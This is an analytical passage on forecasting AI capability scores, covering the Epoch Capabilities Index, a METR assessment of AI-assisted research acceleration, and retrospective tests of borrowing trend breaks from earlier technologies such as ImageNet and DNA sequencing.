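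The ECI did look flat for a while. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on 9 June 2026, three days after the projected inflection point. None of the later models in Epoch's September data beat it, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within about 1.5 points. By mid-August, the record was 2 points below the reasoning trend.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Globaia. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June, implied 168.3 for 19 November, with a 90% interval of 164.7 to 174.4. The score was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and close to the top of the interval. Epoch re-estimates the whole index as it adds models, and Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September page lists it at 126. The 174 may therefore not be on quite the same scale as the trend line, though a change of scale is unlikely to hide a plateau.

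Other developers were at a similar level. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Neon third on its own index, behind the other two models.

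Ge and colleagues were right that the data from early 2026 couldn't rule out an S-curve, but their projection of a plateau in mid-2026 has been wrong so far. A forecaster who trusted it in August, when the record had stood for two months, would have underestimated the November record by about 11 points.

### How long a break takes to detect

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose ability grew steadily and then suddenly sped up, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method estimated the models' abilities from these scores alone, then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models. It reported an acceleration when the slope after the bend exceeded the earlier slope by a set factor.

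The method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months under moderate noise. A fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect. Noise had a much larger effect, with detection taking about four times as long when it rose from half the normal level to four times that level. The method was also 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

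The false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration occurred in one period out of ten and the method never missed one, only 23% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

Applied to the real scores, the method put the break in April 2024, with a 1.95-fold increase in pace. This was below its twofold threshold for detection, so the method didn't detect the arrival of reasoning models, even with more than a year of later data. A true doubling would fall short of that threshold about half the time.

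The scores of leading reasoning models have varied around their ECI trend with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, scores would be more than 2 points above the old trend after two months, which agrees well with the simulations. But a one-time jump of 2 points would look the same at that stage.

To separate the two, the forecaster has to estimate the slope from new models alone. About seven models a year have set a new record. At that rate, even a forecaster who knows the old slope exactly would need around eight months to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope change of about 8 points a year, the size of the change after September 2024. Slope estimates borrowed from earlier technology jumps are most useful during those months.

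### A second acceleration at Anthropic

A new break may already have begun. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after examining internal data and the scores of unreleased models and interviewing staff between August and October. Globaia summarises the findings.

Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

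This is much better evidence than earlier claims about AI speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case about automated research and found it inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 to estimate that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if the estimate is right, models won't necessarily improve proportionally faster, because research also needs computing power.

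However, the November assessment covers one company, and the public can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the increase fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025 and partly caught up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth for the field. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

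In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from the rising share of Anthropic, which had already been growing about tenfold a year. Total revenue growth can accelerate in this way even if no single company's growth does.

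Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Leading reasoning models gained 12.7 points a year up to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and 18.4 points a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.45 times as fast and almost exactly matches METR's figure for all companies. But GPT-5 Pro scored 2 points below the long-run trend, which makes a line starting there steeper. Starting with GPT-5, two months earlier, lowers the ratio to 1.2. The public data up to June therefore gave little reason to add a second break, and Epoch described the whole period since September 2024 as one straight line. Claude Fable 5.2's score strengthens the case for a second break, but one model's score isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope.

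If the pace stays at twice its old rate, 2027 will bring as much progress as two earlier years did, or about 30 points on Anthropic's scale. If each gain in AI speeds up the research behind the next, a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicts four to five years' worth, or 60 to 75 points. Globaia notes that the current data fit both scenarios. The donors from hardware and algorithms can't show which is right either, because none of those technologies, including DNA sequencing, did the research that improved it.

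The first shock, from reasoning models, may not have ended. ImageNet progress slowed about three years after AlexNet, and by December 2026 reasoning models had been out for only two years and three months. If a second acceleration began in October 2025, it overlaps with the first, and any long-run estimate of the effect of reasoning models will include some of it. The estimate for one year after o1-preview is almost unaffected. For two years after, extending the trend in models released up to October 2025 gives an effect of about 18 points above the non-reasoning line, and including models up to June 2026 raises this to about 20. The difference is small so far, but it will grow at longer horizons if the faster pace continues.

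## A retrospective test on the 2024 shock

No donor-adjusted forecast of an AI capability curve seems to exist, but the ECI scores are public, so we can roughly reconstruct one. This reconstruction is an illustration, not a published result. The target is the score of GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0. We make one forecast as of 12 September 2024, using no scores from reasoning models, and another as of 17 December 2024, when o1-mini and o1 had both set records. Scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 version unless another version is named.

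### Two baselines for September 2024

The best model before the shock was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 in June 2024. The earlier pace of improvement is less clear. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, which go back to 2021, the scores of the nine record-setting models from before the shock rose 8.3 points a year, or 7.9 if Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pre-shock models alone therefore give a pace of about 8 points a year. Extending that pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a forecast of 139.0 for GPT-5's release date, which is 11.0 points too low.

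A line through only the five record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 2.3 points a year and reaches 131.3, which is 18.7 points too low. The line is so flat because GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record. The slope also depends heavily on GPT-4's score, for which Epoch's 90% interval is 120.8 to 130.1. The line would rise 6.9 points a year if that score were at the bottom of the interval and fall 1.0 point a year if it were at the top.

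Ho and colleagues wrote that their extrapolation from September 2024 fell slightly short. They estimated the pace before the break at 0.352 units a year, which converts to 8.4 ECI points a year. A forecast from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at that pace falls 10.5 points short, more than a year of progress at the old rate. They may have used a steeper line, or they may have considered a gap of this size slight.

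### Adding the donors

For a single outcome, a positive adjustment helps if it is smaller than twice the baseline's miss. The limit is therefore 21.9 points for the steep baseline and 37.4 for the flat one.

The three usable donors from the earlier table are DNA sequencing (a jump of about 4 years of prior progress and a slope ratio of 1.9), ImageNet (a jump of 3.7 years and a ratio of 4.6) and Stockfish (a jump of 1.7 years and an unknown ratio, which we set to 1). GPT-5 came out 0.90 years after the forecast origin. By then the donors' effects would have been 4.8, 6.9 and 1.7 years of prior progress, or 4.5 on average. Multiplying this average by the target's old pace converts it to ECI points.

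| Donors used | Average effect, in years | Forecast at 8 points a year | Error | Forecast at 2.3 points a year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 139.0 | −11.0 | 131.3 | −18.7 |
| All three | 4.5 | 174.9 | +24.9 | 141.6 | −8.4 |
| Without DNA sequencing | 4.3 | 173.6 | +23.6 | 141.2 | −8.8 |
| Without ImageNet | 3.3 | 165.1 | +15.1 | 138.8 | −11.2 |
| Without Stockfish | 5.9 | 186.1 | +36.1 | 144.8 | −5.2 |

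Whether borrowing works in this test depends on the baseline. The full adjustment more than doubles the error with the steep baseline, and dropping any one donor doesn't fix this. With the flat baseline, the same donors cut the error by more than half, and every smaller pool also reduces it.

A decent argument for the flat baseline is that the pace of 8 points a year already includes the large steps to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so adding the donors' jumps to it counts such gains twice. The old trends for ImageNet and Stockfish each cover a period when the basic method stayed the same, and the comparable period for language models runs from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this argument is easy to accept after seeing the table, and a forecaster who accepted it would have had to rely on a slope that could plausibly have been anywhere from −1 to 7.

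Without adjustment, the steep baseline forecast better than the flat one, missing by 11.0 points. The best comparison for a sceptic is therefore with the flat baseline using all three donors, which missed by 8.4. On that comparison, borrowing reduced the miss by 2.6 points.

With the steep baseline, transferring less than 61% of the donors' average effect would have given a closer forecast than no adjustment. Transferring a quarter gives 148.0, and half gives 157.0. The rough correction for selection bias suggested earlier, which was to transfer about half, would therefore have helped. The donors' own statistics imply transferring almost 90%, which would have made the forecast worse. With the flat baseline, transferring half gives 136.4, which is less accurate than transferring everything.

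The donors differ so much that their forecast is vague, and none of these errors is surprising. Their spread implies that the effect of a new shock should fall within about 3 years of the 4.5-year average roughly two times in three, though even that range is uncertain with only three donors. The actual effect was 1.4 years at the steep pace and 8.2 years at the flat one, both only a little more than one standard deviation from the average.

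### What one score would have added

OpenAI released o1-mini on the day of the first forecast, so using its score breaks the rule against post-shock data. The score is still worth using because a real forecaster would have looked at it.

The donors' average jump, before any change in slope, is 3.1 years. This predicts a record of 156.9 on 12 September with the steep baseline and 136.4 with the flat one. The actual score, set by o1-mini, was 136.6. A forecaster with access to the index could have seen on the first day that multiplying the donor jumps by 8 points a year gave a prediction about 20 points too high.

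The forecaster could then have replaced the predicted jump with the observed one and borrowed only the slope ratio, which averages 2.5 across the donors:

- From o1-mini's score, the old pace of 8 points a year leads to 143.9, and the donors' 20 a year leads to 154.7. The errors are −6.2 and +4.7.
- The old pace of 2.3 leads to 138.7, and the donors' 5.7 leads to 141.8. The errors are −11.3 and −8.2.

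Used this way, the donors help slightly with both baselines. This fits the earlier argument that a forecaster should soon estimate the jump from the target's own scores and use donors to estimate the slope.

### December 2024: a slope from two models

By 17 December the forecaster had two scores from the new regime, 136.6 for o1-mini and 142.7 for o1, released 96 days apart. The line through them rises 22.9 points a year and reaches 157.3 in August, which is 7.3 points too high.

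The line from o1-mini to o1 is steep because of noise. o1-mini scored 0.7 points below the line that Epoch later fitted to all the record-setting reasoning models, and o1 scored 1.6 points above it. Because the interval between the two models was so short, these small errors added almost 9 points a year to the slope.

Shrinking the slope toward a steadier one should therefore help, and the table shows by how much. Every forecast starts from o1's score. The last column uses no donors and only shrinks the new slope toward the old one.

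| Weight on the steadier slope | Donor slope of 20 a year | Donor slope of 5.7 a year | Old slope of 8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 157.3 (+7.3) | 157.3 (+7.3) | 157.3 (+7.3) |
| 25% | 156.8 (+6.8) | 154.6 (+4.6) | 154.9 (+4.9) |
| 50% | 156.4 (+6.4) | 151.8 (+1.8) | 152.5 (+2.5) |
| 75% | 155.9 (+5.9) | 149.1 (−0.9) | 150.2 (+0.2) |
| 100% | 155.4 (+5.4) | 146.3 (−3.7) | 147.8 (−2.2) |

The donor slope of 20 is too close to the noisy slope to correct it. The donor slope of 5.7 works well at intermediate weights, but so does the old slope of 8, which requires no data on chess engines or gene sequencing. Putting all the weight on the old slope is the same as intercept correction, and it misses by 2.2, less than any forecast in the first donor column.

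A forecaster also has to choose the weight before knowing the answer. Using the 1.2-point scatter later found among reasoning models around their trend, inverse-variance weighting gives the donor slope of 5.7 a weight of 63% and produces a forecast of 150.4, which is almost exactly right. The same rule gives the donor slope of 20 a weight of 12% and produces a forecast of 157.1. The weight is so low because multiplying the donors' disagreement by 8 makes it very large.

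Refitting the old trend matters here as well. By mid-December three more leading non-reasoning models had come out, and a line through all eight rises 5.4 points a year instead of 2.3. Multiplying 5.4 by the donors' ratio gives 13.5 points a year, close to the 14 that reasoning models went on to sustain. Putting full weight on the 13.5 slope gives a forecast of 151.3. The donors' contribution therefore went from poor to excellent when the baseline included three more months of non-reasoning models.

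The forecast also depends on which donors are in the pool. Without ImageNet, the average slope ratio falls to 1.45, and at 8 points a year the forecast is 150.1, which misses by a tenth of a point. Without Stockfish, whose ratio is a guess, the forecast is 159.3, worse than ignoring the donors. Someone who already knew the result could easily make a convincing case for excluding ImageNet, on the grounds that image recognition was never a suitable analogy for language models.

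### A forecast from the mechanism

Forecasters at the time used other methods. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* based its forecast on training compute. OpenAI had indicated that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly meaning compute for reasoning training, and o3 had followed o1 by only four months. Growth at that rate could continue only while reasoning training remained a small part of total training compute.

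The article had to estimate how small that part was from scattered evidence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, had probably used about 6 × 10²³ operations for its reasoning training, while the largest complete training runs exceeded 10²⁶. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, closing that roughly 170-fold gap would take seven to eleven months. After that, reasoning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow too.

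Other outlets made the conclusion sound firmer. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) attributed the warning to Epoch's Josh You, who had written that progress "may slow down after this point as well" and had allowed that better data or algorithms might keep it going.

The ECI rose 4.4 points between o1 and o3, as reasoning compute grew tenfold. If reasoning compute accounted for all of that gain, three tenfold increases a year would add about 13 points a year, and fourfold annual growth would add only 2.6. The strong version of the warning therefore implies that progress should have slowed to about a fifth of its pace by mid-2026.

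The expected slowdown did not happen. The record score rose 14.4 points a year from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the same as the long-run pace, and the November 2026 score of 174 is higher still. Either reasoning compute had more room to grow than the estimates implied, or it was never the only cause of the gains. We can't tell which from the scores.

For the GPT-5 target, though, the mechanism gave the right direction. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted rapid gains over the next few increases in scale. It also predicted much better results soon because little had been spent on reinforcement learning by then, and it cited a colleague's prediction that progress would accelerate in 2025. One more tenfold increase in scale at the same exchange rate would have put the August record at about 151. This forecast is much easier than the September one, because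 it covers less than four months and is nearly the same as extending a straight line from o1 through o3.

Whether that prediction came true depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. The record rose by 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, faster than the old pace of 8 points a year but slower than the 16.5-point rise in calendar 2024, which included the jump to reasoning models.

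A forecaster can use a mechanism, but not an average of old technology jumps, to judge when a fast phase might end. Deriving a date and a score from the mechanism requires several uncertain estimates, and at least one of them was wrong in this case.

### Forecasts from curves and from people

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast agent benchmark scores from trends alone in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six ways to predict a benchmark score from either release date or training compute. Some predicted the score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score with an S-curve.

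They back-tested the routes on 38 models, using an expanding window to fit each route to older models and predict newer ones. For leading models, predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 8.2 points when the forecast went through a common factor extracted from several benchmarks, and to 9.5 when it went through Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users' votes between pairs of answers. This mildly supports forecasting a broad index first, as in the ECI exercise. But some test windows were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

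For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the Arena route because those ratings were available for nearly every leading model. They warned that most of their data predated reasoning models and that progress might be faster than predicted. The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the results at the end of 2025 and the median forecast from an AI Digest survey of 421 people, as Epoch AI reported them. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored on a scale where 1 matches human experts.

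| Benchmark | Forecast from curves | Median human forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

All three forecasts ignored the new paradigm, but the curves were too low on two benchmarks and too high on the third, which tests coding. Adding the same positive shock effect to each would have made the coding forecast worse. A common upward shift of less than about 0.9 in log-odds would still have lowered the total squared error across all three, if RE-Bench is treated as a share of the maximum of 1.67 that Pimpale and colleagues assumed. Borrowing from earlier technology jumps could therefore have helped on average while hurting on the coding benchmark, the best known of the three. But nobody made such a forecast, and all three series reflect the same shock.

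The comparison is a slightly unfair test of the curves. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the table uses forecasts for models with heavily optimised tools and prompts. For models with a simple setup, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% and 55%, respectively. They had only simple-setup data for RE-Bench, which probably explains part of the forecast error there. The RE-Bench result also covers only five of the seven tasks.

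Human forecasters did about as well as the curves on two benchmarks and much better on RE-Bench. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Some of them submitted forecasts after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* says that later entries were generally more bullish. But one entrant, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, had registered forecasts on 13 December 2024, before that announcement and four days before the second origin here. The entrant judged them somewhat too bullish on benchmarks, so a forecaster could evidently expect fast progress at that date without a formal donor pool.

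### What weakens the ECI exercise

The index didn't exist in 2024, and Epoch AI explains that a model's score can change even when that model has no new results. The exceptions are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores are fixed to set the scale. The test's starting point and outcome are therefore fixed by definition, but everything between them that determines the slopes can change.

The shifts are large enough to change the test's result. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, converted to ECI points, o1-mini scores 138.3 and o1 scores 141.2. The slope between them is then 10.9 points a year instead of 22.9, and the December forecast is 148.1, slightly too low, so there would have been no overshoot for the donors to correct. Current scores also shift. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in *The Epoch Brief*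 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

The choice of target date also makes the baseline look worse, because the test ends on a release day, when records jump. A day earlier the record was 147.5, held by o3-pro, and the steep baseline would have missed by 8.5 points instead of 11.0.

Hindsight also affected the choice of donors. ImageNet and DNA sequencing are on the list because they are famous, and the decision to drop superconductors and jet cars was based on how extreme their effects were. That decision was sensible, and a forecaster could have made it in 2024, but nobody wrote it down then.

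Finally, there is only one shock. The dozens of forecasts in the exercise all share the same outcome, so they amount to a sensitivity analysis of a single case, and counting how many of them the donors improved would be misleading. If GPT-5 had come out three months later or OpenAI had skipped o1-mini, many of the signs would be different.

### A fair test

A proper test would start by publicly registering, before the next shock, a list of donors and the rule for choosing them. The rule should select episodes by a documented change of method, regardless of what happened to the curve afterwards. The registration should also fix each donor's dates and estimated effects, any matching features, and the fraction to transfer.

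Above all, the method needs a fixed rule for the baseline. In this test, changing the window for the old trend affected the forecast more than dropping any one donor did. A workable rule would be to fit the old trend to the record-setting models of the previous three years, start the forecast from the latest record, and measure every donor's old trend in the same way. Three years may be the wrong window, but everyone would be using the same one.

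The test also needs a rule for declaring a shock, such as a score more than two standard deviations above the trend. The rule will produce some false alarms, and adding a donor effect after one makes the forecast worse. The results should include those cases because they reduce the method's overall accuracy.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is a good template for scoring. Epoch measured errors at its main horizon of six months and at four others (the next record, and three, nine and twelve months), and checked whether leaving out any single observation changed the ranking. A donor test could do the same from a new origin each month, on several benchmarks that cover different skills. Targets should be fixed calendar dates. The forecaster should save a copy of the index at each origin, or use raw benchmark scores, which don't change when the index is refitted.

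The donor forecast would compete against at least three others: the old trend left alone, the old trend restarted from the latest record, and a trend refitted as new scores arrive. The refitted trend is probably the hardest to beat after the first few months, but it can forecast less than the current record, even though a record can't fall. In December 2024, a single line through all seven record-setters to that point would have predicted 142.1 for the following August, slightly less than o1 had already scored. Epoch's current line has the same problem, giving 170.0 for 1 January 2027, below the record already set in November. In a fair test, no competing forecast would be lower than the current record.

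Forecasting several benchmarks every month produces many errors to average but few independent cases. Twelve forecasts made in the year after one shock mostly measure the same thing, so the analysis should average errors within each shock before comparing shocks. The earlier calculation suggested that even a favourable test needs about a dozen shocks. AI won't produce that many paradigm shocks soon, so the rest would have to come from other technologies. Each past episode would serve in turn as the target, with its later values hidden and only earlier episodes used as donors.
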